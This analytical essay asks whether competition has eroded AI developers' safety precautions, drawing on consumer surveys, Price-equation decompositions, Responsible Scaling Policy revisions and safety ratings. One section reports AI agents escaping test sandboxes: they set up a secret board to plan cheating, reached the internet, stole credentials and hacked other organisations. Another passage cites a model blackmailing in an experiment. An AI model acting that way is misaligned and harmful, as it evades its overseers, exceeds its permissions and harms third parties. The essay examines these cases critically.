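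Consumers distinguish between developers when surveyed. For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June and weighted the results to represent the country's adult users. Among respondents who ranked both assistants in a pair for trustworthiness, 59% put Claude above ChatGPT and 66% put it above Google's Gemini. Zou works for Profound, which sells marketing software, but the results do not obviously serve the company's interests.

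Anthropic's safety brand probably doesn't explain much of this trust.

| Assistant | Non-users who know of it and rank it among their three most trusted |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 60% |
| ChatGPT | 54% |
| Claude | 41% |

Among Claude's own users the figure was 76%. If Anthropic's public statements about safety had persuaded people, Claude should have done better among those who knew it only by reputation. Zou's survey can't show whether using Claude makes people trust it or people who already trust it are more likely to use it.

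### What do business customers choose?

Purchases are better evidence than opinions, because survey respondents can praise safety without paying for it. *Demand for LLMs* (2025), which uses records from the model-switching service OpenRouter, found that customers adopted improved models quickly and that demand for a new model settled within a few weeks. OpenRouter's usage study, *State of AI* (2026), concludes that many users will pay extra for quality, capabilities or stability.

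Stability protects the buyer, so these results are some evidence that buyers will pay for that kind of safety. They provide almost no evidence about demand for safeguards that protect outsiders, because neither study isolates the effect of such safeguards on sales. OpenRouter's traffic also comes disproportionately from programming and role-playing apps, and a bank or hospital might choose differently.

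The survey result most favourable to Anthropic comes from Menlo Ventures, one of its investors. In 2024 Menlo surveyed 600 IT decision-makers at American companies and reported their reasons for moving to a new model:

| Reason | Share who gave it |
|---|---|
| Security and safety | 46% |
| Price | 44% |
| Performance | 42% |
| Expanded capabilities | 41% |

Safety came first in Menlo's survey, but a sample of this size has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the order means little. Menlo also combined security with safety, so a manager worried about leaks of company data would give the same answer as one worried about biological weapons, and the first concern is probably much more common. Menlo itself attributed Anthropic's gains that year to some companies moving from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had become the leading model.

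No good public study seems to have measured what businesses will pay to protect outsiders. Researchers could offer purchasing managers two otherwise identical models, one with stronger safeguards against misuse, vary the prices, and compare the answers with real contracts. For now, customers' resistance to Anthropic's 30-day data storage is probably the best evidence. But those customers objected to one method of detecting misuse, and some might have paid for another.

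### What will consumers pay for?

Researchers know more about consumers, mainly from choice experiments, in which people choose between products with different features and prices. Their choices show how much they would pay for a feature. Zou gave each participant six choices between two imaginary AI subscriptions, with the option of taking neither.

| Feature | Average value per month |
|---|---|
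| No human reads the conversations | $11.20 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 |
| The developer does not train its models on the conversations | $2.97 |

For highly sensitive tasks, the value of avoiding human readers rose to $15.24.

These amounts probably overstate what people would spend, because the subscriptions were imaginary and Zou left out the cases where people chose neither. More than 80% of participants said they were concerned about how companies use their data, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Lack of knowledge may explain part of the gap, since about 60% did not know whether their assistant's developer trained models on their conversations.

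All three features protect the user, but the most valuable one can conflict with protecting other people, because a developer may need human reviewers to investigate suspected misuse. If Zou's results are even roughly right, human review would make a subscription less attractive, and a developer that used it would have to charge less or offer something else in return.

*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tested demand for data protection with real money. Its 610 participants, recruited online, could let an AI system use their personal data to choose products for them. This increased their earnings, but the data might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm, which would then offer them a worse deal. For a second round, participants could bid for a label guaranteeing no leak. Winning bidders paid a randomly drawn price instead of their bid, which gave them reason to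 bid what the label was worth to them. On average, people bid at least as much as the protection was worth in expected earnings.

Uncertainty about the risk also affected participants' choices. When they knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, about half used the AI, whether the threat was a leak or an equivalent random charge. When they knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, the threat of a leak put more people off. Developers may therefore be able to sell safety by proving it. But the stakes were small, with 50 of the experiment's coins worth one dollar, and the label was perfectly reliable, whereas real safety claims are much harder to verify.

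Consumers don't always reward features that are good for them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed data on 1,396 people who had rated 29,347 answers from 21 AI models in late 2023. Before using the models, participants rated the importance of safe answers at 80.5 out of 100 on average. But when they rated answers, cautious wording made almost no difference, and answers with more refusals or disclaimers scored lower.

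This is weaker evidence of hypocrisy than it appears. Chen and colleagues counted cautious phrases, and that count had almost no connection with how safe people thought an answer was. Early chatbots also refused requests clumsily, and an irritating disclaimer may not protect anyone. The results suggest that users dislike visible caution, but they may still care about safety.

The evidence on flattery is more encouraging. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants who did not know which version they were using disliked a chatbot that agreed with them more than the ordinary version did. So making a chatbot more flattering would not win over these users. But chatbots may already flatter users about as much as they like, which could still be more than is good for them.

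Nobody seems to have published a choice experiment on what people would pay to protect strangers from AI misuse or a catastrophe. Studies of energy use come closest, since most of the environmental damage falls on others. König, Wurster and Siewert (2021) studied how people choose between personal AI assistants in *Consumers Are Willing to Pay a Price for Explainable, But Not for Green AI*. The sample was more than 1,000 people in Germany, according to the version published in 2022. Participants hardly cared about energy efficiency. They valued explanations of how the assistant worked, but even a small extra cost outweighed that benefit. König and colleagues concluded that consumer demand was unlikely to produce greener AI and that regulation would be necessary.

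*Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) found that people who saw how much energy AI models used were much more likely to choose a smaller one, especially if they cared about the environment. This suggests that consumers may consider harm to others when they can see it at the moment of choice, although choosing a smaller model is not the same as paying more. The rush to Claude in March 2026 also followed heavy publicity. Most safeguards against misuse never get that kind of attention, and a developer can't easily show customers the attacks its safeguards prevented.

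## Has the care survived along with the firms?

A developer under commercial pressure might keep the safeguards that help it sell its products and cut those that protect people other than its customers. If it then grew quickly, people would cite its growth as proof that careful companies can compete, but selection arguments also predict this outcome. Anthropic's rise past OpenAI counts against those arguments only if Anthropic was still paying for similar precautions when it took the lead.

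### Separating growth from change

An equation George Price published in 1970 separates two ways a population's average can change. Average height can rise because tall parents have more children, or because children grow taller than their parents. Similarly, an industry's average level of care can change because careful developers win customers, or because individual developers become more or less careful.

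Let s be a developer's share of sales and z its score for care at the start, and let s′ and z′ be the same quantities at the end. Average care, weighted by sales, is the sum of s × z over all developers, so it changes by

Σs′z′ − Σsz.

Adding Σs′z and subtracting it again leaves the total alone but allows a useful regrouping:

change in average care = Σ(s′ − s)z + Σs′(z′ − z).

The s′ − s term measures selection between firms, and it is positive when the developers that started out more careful gained share. The z′ − z term measures change within firms.

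Anthropic's revenue run-rate rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to about $80 billion in October 2026, while OpenAI's rose from about $20 billion to about $50 billion. Suppose, using invented scores, that Anthropic's care fell from 70 points to 60 over that time and OpenAI's fell from 50 to 45.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the two companies' sales, end of 2025 | 31.0% | 69.0% | 100% |
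| Share, October 2026 | 61.5% | 38.5% | 100% |
| Selection between firms, in points | +21.4 | −15.3 | +6.1 |
| Change within firms, in points | −6.2 | −1.9 | −8.1 |

Average care, weighted by spending, fell from 56.2 to 54.2 points even though the more careful company doubled its share.

How the equation divides the total is partly a convention. With starting shares and final scores as the weights, selection adds 4.6 points and change within firms subtracts 6.6. The two companies count partner sales differently, but the effect is fairly small, since raising OpenAI's run-rate by 40% at both dates gives 5.8 and −7.7. The equation also measures Anthropic's gain in share but not its cause, so a positive selection term does not mean that customers were rewarding care.

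### Anthropic's promise to pause

Real care scores would have to reflect what developers do, and the best-documented change is in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The original policy (Anthropic, 2023) set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. An ASL-3 model, for example, would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep itself running. Each level required its own protections against misuse and theft. Anthropic would pause training or delay the release if it became able to build a model before it had the matching protections.

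Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. It wrote that it could not justify dangerous models of its own by pointing to its rivals' models, because that reasoning leads to a race to the bottom. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the policy's later revisions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund for the research institute GovAI, explains how the policy's treatment of rivals changed.

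| Version | Main change | What happens if rivals are less careful |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Promise to pause when protections are not ready | Nothing, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Testing every six months instead of three, with fewer fixed methods | Anthropic might lower its own requirements |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No more promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below | As before |
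| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | As before |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause; public goals and regular risk reports instead | Anthropic keeps its existing protections but need not add the stronger ones |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases; more powers for its Trust | As before |

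The two revisions of spring 2025 came just before Anthropic first applied ASL-3 protections, in May, and each made an approaching requirement easier to meet. Anthropic had reasons for both. It thought that defining whole levels in advance added needless complexity, and it added new danger thresholds in the same revision. It excluded sophisticated insiders because so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the risk. These arguments are reasonable, but a company loosening its rules for convenience could have made them too.

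Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included, in a footnote, the clause about rivals added in October 2024. Under this clause, Anthropic might lower its protections if another developer crossed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. If it did so, it would have to admit how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become and press the US government to act.

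### Why Anthropic dropped it

With version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, the company separated its own plans from measures it recommends to the whole industry. Security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves, for instance, is now only a recommendation. Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress into one, in two situations:

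- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. It will then wait until it is at least as careful as they are.

The promise about a lead closely follows the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Anthropic will judge for itself whether the lead exists, and the evidence may rarely be clear because leads in this industry last only months.

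Anthropic described the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons besides competition in its announcement. It said that tests had become too ambiguous to show when a model crosses a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but slower laboratory trials had not shown that the risk was high. More powerful models were available by the time those trials finished. Anthropic also said that American politics had turned against regulation, and that some protections might be impossible for a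 single company. The research organisation RAND had judged its own highest security standard "currently not possible".

Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could force the company to accept very expensive protections or a pause.

### How much did Anthropic give up?

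Critics treat the revision as a broken promise. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic abandoned commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. Reviewers for its *AI Safety Index* (2026) complained of a "moving goalpost" and urged Anthropic to restore the commitment.

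The promise had been conditional since 2024, as Anthropic's defenders can point out, but the company did not present it that way at first. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic called the pause perhaps the policy's most notable feature and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic gave people the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it.

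Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to view it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also note that Anthropic did not weaken any protection already in place. Still, they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so openly under the old policy would have caused a scandal. They worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. They also argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

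Anthropic had never paused under the promise it dropped, so it is hard to tell how much care was lost with it. The decision is stronger evidence about competition. The company that had done most to promote a race to the top gave up its best-known restraint before any rival had gained from its caution, and named competition as a main reason. The selection argument can apply before a firm loses money, because managers who expect to lose will change course early. However, managers who found the promise inconvenient might also have blamed their rivals, and the technical problems Anthropic described would exist without any competition.

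### OpenAI's clause and the conditional pause

OpenAI added a clause about rivals to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, six months after Anthropic added one to its policy, which does roughly the same job. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

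When this clause appeared, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it and of OpenAI's decision to make testing for large-scale disinformation voluntary. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a more basic objection, that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI left open how sure it must be that its safeguards work. If that is right, the clause changes little, because the requirements it loosens were already vague.

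As written, OpenAI's clause is now stricter than Anthropic's policy. OpenAI starts with its full safeguards and may relax them if a rival is careless, while Anthropic starts with fewer obligations and adds some if its rivals are careful or far behind. OpenAI does not appear to have used its clause, so this difference is so far only in the wording. But the order of events is awkward for Anthropic's theory of a race to the top, because developers can copy each other's exceptions as easily as each other's safeguards.

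By mid-2026 the leading companies were saying they could slow down only if they did so together. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development within days of each other, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause too. All of them made this conditional on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that outsiders could verify. None offered to go first or defined what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

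An offer like this requires nothing of a company until others accept it. It may still be sincere, because a company that expects to lose by stopping alone can want everyone to stop. A company's lobbying is better evidence of sincerity, since binding rules would provide the coordination that companies say they need. The institute found that leaders' reassuring statements did not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, a list that did not include Anthropic.

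### Precautions that stayed or became stricter

Anthropic has dropped a promise about future models but kept most of the protections on its current ones. In 2023 it expected ASL-3 to impose "difficult, binding constraints". It now says it met them at reasonable cost, partly by developing filters for weapons-related requests. Those filters later became much cheaper to run. It expected roughly 5% to 10% of its employees to work on ASL-3 security. If that proportion held in June 2026, when it had about 5,000 staff, 250 to 500 people were working on security. That is a large expense, although the security also protects Anthropic's most valuable trade secrets.

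Even Anthropic's retreat over stored data, announced in September 2026, left it with an arrangement close to its original policy. In 2023 it planned to have data from ASL-3 models kept for 30 days, by the customer where appropriate.

Anthropic has taken on some new obligations. It must publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including unreleased ones that could pose significant extra risks. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers. If a rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic must also make a significant effort to match it, though it need not delay a release to do so.

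These obligations have limits. Anthropic sets the goals in its safety plan and grades its own progress. In April it announced that it had achieved two of them. One was to launch some ambitious security research projects, which is much easier than completing them. In July it stopped promising to show the unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance, and now guarantees them to at least 200 employees, about 4% of the June workforce. It said that some of the information had become too sensitive to share widely.

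Other developers have taken up parts of the original policy. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic's, and California, New York and the European Union have since built on them in law. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for legal compliance, OpenAI says it will also keep using its voluntary framework, including where its practices go beyond the law. Such laws make it harder to tell which precautions would have survived competition without legal support.

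### Agents outside their test environments

Written policies are weak evidence of how well a company follows them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed failures in one of the most basic precautions, keeping an AI system contained while testing how well it can hack.

OpenAI's failure lasted longer. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that, instead of answering cybersecurity questions, some OpenAI models set up a secret message board in May to exchange ideas for cheating. They used it through June and eventually reached the internet. Staff discovered the escape and cleaned up the system, but two days later the agents got out again unnoticed. OpenAI shut them down only after they broke into the network of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July.

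The news led Anthropic to check its own records. Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that the company searched more than 141,000 test runs and found three incidents. The models were doing an exercise in a practice system, which had been left connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, Irregular, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Two of the models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, were Anthropic products, and the third was for internal research. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) reports that the models stole login details and uploaded malicious software to real code libraries.

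OpenAI and Anthropic had both relaxed their models' safeguards to see what the models could do, and the models were still trying to complete their tests. Experts quoted by Axios blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that the companies' incidents were not equally serious. But both later admitted that the incidents had gone further than they first reported, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. The companies put much of the blame on small operational mistakes and on impossible tasks that led the agents to cheat.

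The UK government's AI Security Institute reported further cases from its own tests of the two companies' models, so the problem was not limited to companies under commercial pressure. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and had not told them to stay off it.

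Anthropic had some warning. In April it disclosed that Mythos Preview had escaped from a restricted test system when told to try, then posted details of the escape online, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026).

Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. Nobody at Anthropic noticed them until a rival's disclosure prompted the search, which reflects worse on the company than the rate does. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic had promised to monitor logs of internal use of ASL-3 models for unexpected attempts to act in the real world.

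These failures are weaker evidence of declining care than they may seem. Testing for dangerous abilities is a costly precaution, and a developer that skipped it would have had nothing to disclose. No one has shown that either company cut corners to release a model sooner. Test environments that could contain the models of 2024 may not contain those of 2026. If so, a company's precautions can become inadequate even if it hasn't reduced them, and a fair score would have to account for how capable the models have become.

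### What independent ratings show

The Future of Life Institute publishes the best-known ratings about twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, it collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous abilities to whistleblower protection. The evidence came from public documents and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven experts graded each company in each area and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged their grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3. The earlier scores below come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

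| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |

Seven of the eight scores fell, and the simple average dropped from 1.56 to 1.39. The three leaders' scores hardly changed. OpenAI's letter grade went from C+ to C only because its score slipped just below the boundary at 2.3. If the six areas count equally, a company's score falls by about 0.007 when one expert marks one area a single step lower, so a couple of such decisions could account for Anthropic's entire decline.

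Over a longer period, the leaders' grades have improved. *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post quoting the magazine IEEE Spectrum, reports that in the first edition Anthropic received a C and OpenAI was one of five companies that received a D+ or lower. Companies may have become more careful since then, or they may have learned to publish what the experts look for.

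The index seems poor at detecting the kind of change that matters most here. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B− in the edition after it dropped its pause commitment, even though the experts condemned that decision. They presumably gave credit for a more detailed framework and promises of outside audits. Another ten indicators concern what companies disclose and which public commitments they support, including a statement on superintelligence that the institute itself organised. The evidence also stops at 3 June 2026, before the companies disclosed that their agents had escaped.

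A rating from SaferAI, a French nonprofit, was more sensitive to weakened promises. The summary page *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0* reports that SaferAI lowered its score for Anthropic's policy from 2.2 to 1.9 and placed it in the "weak" category. The page links the cut to the February 2026 revision, but SaferAI announced the same cut in October 2024, after version 2.0, so the page probably has the wrong date. If so, at least one outside group thought Anthropic's written promises were getting weaker well before the company dropped its commitment to pause.

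### The published scores in Price's equation

The two latest editions of the institute's index are similar enough for a rough calculation. They share 35 indicators, and the two additions cover safety incidents and military use. With the same sales shares as before, the equation gives these results for Anthropic and OpenAI:

| | Invented scores (0 to 100) | Published scores (0 to 4.3) |
|---|---|---|
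| Selection between firms | +6.1 | +0.11 |
| Change within firms | −8.1 | −0.02 |
| Change in average care | −2.0 | +0.09 |

On the published scores, average care rose slightly, from 2.42 to 2.51, because customers moved towards the higher-rated company and neither company's rating changed much. The October sales figures are several months later than the evidence behind the ratings, but using Anthropic's run-rate for May and four times OpenAI's second-quarter revenue instead gives a similar increase of 0.10. The calculation leaves out Google, the third-ranked developer, because it does not report its AI sales separately.

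The increase would disappear if Anthropic's care had really fallen by 0.16 points, only about half a step between letter grades, instead of 0.01. Someone who thinks the pause commitment was worth that much, or that the July disclosures should lower Anthropic's score by that much, will conclude that average care did not rise.

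## Could something other than safety explain the results?

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in 2026 while its safety ratings barely moved. But a company can be both careful and successful without one causing the other, and Anthropic had several advantages that a careless rival could also have had. Some are other reasons for its sales. Others are confounders, which affect both a firm's care and its success and so can make one look like the cause of the other.

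| Rival explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| An early lead in coding tools | Growth speeds up when the tools become good and slows when rivals catch up |
| A focus on business customers | Strong sales to companies and weak sales to consumers, whatever the developer's safety practices |
| Experienced founders | Other companies founded by leading researchers also do well |
| Access to computing power | The developers with the most computing power sell the most |
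| A fast-growing market | Careful and careless developers all grow |

### Coding tools and business customers

The timing of Anthropic's growth fits the coding explanation well. Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with its own coding agents in April and May, according to the research firm Sacra. Claude Code passed $1 billion in annualised revenue that November and reached $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to inter.capital. Josh You and Lynette Bye suggest in *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) that coding agents crossed a critical threshold around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic's annualised revenue then more than tripled in three months.

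OpenAI's revenue had jumped similarly earlier. Its language models earned at most tens of millions of dollars a year before ChatGPT, and $1 billion on an annualised basis in 2023. The first company with a popular new kind of AI product can evidently multiply its revenue more than tenfold without Anthropic's reputation for safety.

Claude Code provided only about 18% of Anthropic's run-rate revenue in February 2026. That figure excludes revenue from programmers who use Claude through other companies' tools, so coding's full share must be larger.

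It is less clear how long a lead in coding lasts. In June Rolfes noted that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of practical programming, against 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. He expected this advantage to fade quickly but thought customers would find it hard to switch. Sacra disagrees about switching, and says companies often use both developers and move work between them as new models appear. By late November the two companies' best public models were level on a general index of capability and had the same list price, according to Parekh's *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026). The coding explanation predicts the slowdown in Anthropic's growth in the third quarter, when rivals improved, but the recovery in October is harder to explain this way.

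Anthropic benefited from focusing on businesses partly because OpenAI put consumers first. 凤凰网科技's *领先优势丧失、上市蒙阴影，OpenAI如何被Anthropic反超？* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, says Sam Altman had staked OpenAI's growth on ChatGPT subscriptions while the company also pursued video generators, consumer devices and chips. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, calls OpenAI's preference for consumers a key mistake. Axios credits Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on businesses.

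That focus cannot be the whole explanation. Cohere, a Canadian developer, has also concentrated on business customers and remains tiny by comparison.

The timing of customers' decisions doesn't separate the possible causes either. DoNews' *把OpenAI按在地上摩擦，Anthropic怎么做到的？* (2026) reports that 34.4% of businesses counted by the payments company Ramp were paying Anthropic in April, which put it ahead of OpenAI for the first time. In January the figure had been about one in five. During those three months Claude Code grew quickly, Anthropic defied the Pentagon, and it dropped its general promise to pause. Its coding tools, its principles or its willingness to relax them could each explain the new customers.

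Customers also leave for reasons unrelated to safeguards. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its AI spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a rival legal product. If Anthropic had tightened a filter that week, observers might have blamed the filter for the lost business.

### Founders and computing power

Even some of Dario Amodei's fiercest critics admire his technical judgement. 虎嗅网's *不要恨达里奥，那会影响你的判断力* ("Don't hate Dario, it will affect your judgement", 2026) calls him a hypocrite but credits him with seeing early that AI improves as developers use more computing power. He set out this idea in 2017 and worked on GPT-2, GPT-3 and the research that measured the effect. At Anthropic he concentrated on programming and agents instead of fashionable work on images and video.

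People usually praise a founder's judgement after the company succeeds, so earlier evidence is more useful. In November 2023, when Anthropic's revenue run-rate was only about $100 million, OpenAI's board offered Amodei the chief executive job or a merger of the two companies, according to Dubach. Amodei declined both. The offer shows that well-informed people rated him highly before Anthropic had large sales, although a board worried about safety may have wanted him partly for his caution.

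Expertise is a confounder, because the founders who knew how to build powerful models were also the ones who wanted to build them carefully. But expertise doesn't guarantee success. Ilya Sutskever and Mustafa Suleyman were as distinguished as Anthropic's founders, yet Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence has no product and Suleyman's Inflection lost most of its staff.

Computing power is a poor explanation of why Anthropic overtook OpenAI. OpenAI has about 35% more computing power than Anthropic, according to 虎嗅网. Rolfes reports that Anthropic was so short of computing power that it agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for access to more than 220,000 chips. Computing power better explains the gap between Anthropic and small developers such as Conjecture.

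### A market that more than tripled

By You and Bye's figures, Anthropic and OpenAI's combined run-rate grew from about $30 billion at the end of 2025 to $105 billion by August 2026. Anthropic's part grew from $9 billion to $65 billion. If Anthropic had kept its 30% share, it would have reached about $32 billion, so market growth accounts for roughly 40% of its gain and its larger share accounts for the rest. This split is rough because Anthropic's own success helped expand the market.

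Suppose customers had disliked Anthropic's safeguards so much that its market share halved, to 15%. Its revenue run-rate would still have risen 75% in eight months, to about $16 billion. In a market growing this fast, survival and even rapid growth are almost no evidence that customers tolerate safeguards. Only Anthropic's actual gain in share is informative, and coding tools or OpenAI's mistakes could have produced it.

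### Could safety research have made Claude better?

Some safety research has improved AI products. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published a method for training AI systems on people's choices between pairs of results. They wanted AI to pursue goals that are hard to specify. OpenAI later used a version of the method to train InstructGPT, and its testers preferred a model trained this way to a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times larger. OpenAI also used this approach to train ChatGPT.

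Every large developer soon adopted the technique, so it can't explain Anthropic's lead in 2026. The case that Anthropic's later research gave it an advantage is much weaker. inter.capital argues that Anthropic's legal structure and steady publication of safety research won over regulated industries. But inter.capital is an investor that wants others to value Anthropic highly, and nobody seems to have measured the effect on sales.

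Safety research doesn't always make a developer's models better behaved. In an Anthropic experiment cited by 虎嗅网, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of trials, while DeepSeek-R1, from a company with much less safety research, did so in 79%. This was one artificial scenario, but it is a reason not to assume customers were buying a safer product.

If safety research improved Claude, product quality would be part of safety's effect on sales as well as an alternative explanation for them. Comparing only developers with equally good models would then miss the sales that came from safety research making a model better. But if talented founders produced both the good model and the good research, the comparison would be right to exclude the sales due to model quality. The record contains too few developers to tell which explanation is closer to the truth.

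If safety research earns more than it costs, its success would be very weak evidence of whether a developer can afford a safeguard that only loses money.

### Does success pay for good conduct?

Commercial success may also make companies more careful, rather than the other way around. In the best-known study of this possibility, *The Corporate Social Performance-Financial Performance Link* (1997), Waddock and Graves examined 469 large American companies, using an independent firm's ratings of how each treated its employees, its community and the environment, among other things. They compared profits in 1989 with conduct in 1990, then conduct in 1990 with profits in 1991, allowing for size, debt and industry.

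Waddock and Graves found that profitable companies behaved better the next year. They explained this by slack resources, meaning that companies with money to spare can spend some of it on good conduct. Companies that behaved better also earned more the following year, although this link was not statistically significant for profit measured as a return on shareholders' equity. Waddock and Graves suggested a virtuous circle, in which profit pays for good conduct and good conduct brings more profit.

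The one-year gaps are weaker evidence of cause and effect than they appear. A well-run company may be profitable in 1989, behave well in 1990 and be profitable again in 1991 because the same able managers ran it throughout. Waddock and Graves did not control for earlier profits when they tested whether conduct predicted later profits. They also raised the possibility of "posturing", where managers spend just enough to look responsible.

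A replication by Zhao and Murrell (2016), *Revisiting the corporate social performance‐financial performance link*, used a larger sample over a longer period and cast doubt on the original results. They concluded that good conduct may not improve financial performance. So research on ordinary companies gives Anthropic's supporters little reason to presume that care is profitable.

Slack does not explain why Anthropic cared about safety in the first place. Anthropic published its promise to pause in 2023, when its revenue for the year was $41 million, and dropped it in early 2026, when revenue was rising fast. OpenAI also gave up restraints as it became richer. Both histories count against the simplest version of the slack theory, in which companies restrain themselves more as they get richer. But Anthropic had investors' money long before it had profits, and only a company with a lot of money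 could employ hundreds of people on security or absorb a $2 billion charge for matching staff donations.

How companies use spare money also matters. Anne-Laure Boncori studied industrial companies in the S&P 500 and found that managers used spare money to address social issues but not to reduce their companies' environmental impact. A rich AI developer might similarly spend generously on causes its staff and neighbours notice and much less on reducing the dangers of its own product.

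### Why success makes principles look wise

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect, people's tendency to let a general impression shape their judgement of particular qualities. Rosenzweig (2007), in *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance*, argues that the effect distorts much of what people believe about business. Observers who call a company's leader visionary and its culture strong while sales are rising will call the company arrogant and complacent once sales fall, even though it has hardly changed.

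Rosenzweig describes an experiment in which the organisational psychologist Barry Staw told some groups that they had performed well and others that they had performed badly, although all had done about equally well. Members of the supposedly successful groups remembered better communication and more openness to change.

The effect appears over a longer period in accounts of the engineering company ABB. In *What do we think happened at ABB?*, Rosenzweig finds that journalists and academics attributed the company's rise to its chief executive, complex organisation and culture, then attributed its fall to the same three factors.

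Commentators who now praise Anthropic for its focus and blame OpenAI for its side projects may be judging by results. ChatGPT looked like a side project in November 2022, when OpenAI's staff did not expect a hit. If video generation had become the industry's biggest business, Anthropic's decision to ignore it might now look narrow-minded. Commentators could judge Anthropic's principles by results too. Refusing the Pentagon seems shrewd after a record share sale, but it would probably have seemed self-destructive if customers had left.

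Rosenzweig recommends using evidence that can't be biased by knowledge of a company's success. The length of a delay, the date of a policy change and the share of harmless requests that a filter refuses meet this standard fairly well, but interviews about Anthropic's culture don't. Expert safety ratings fall in between, because the experts work from documents but know which company is most successful.

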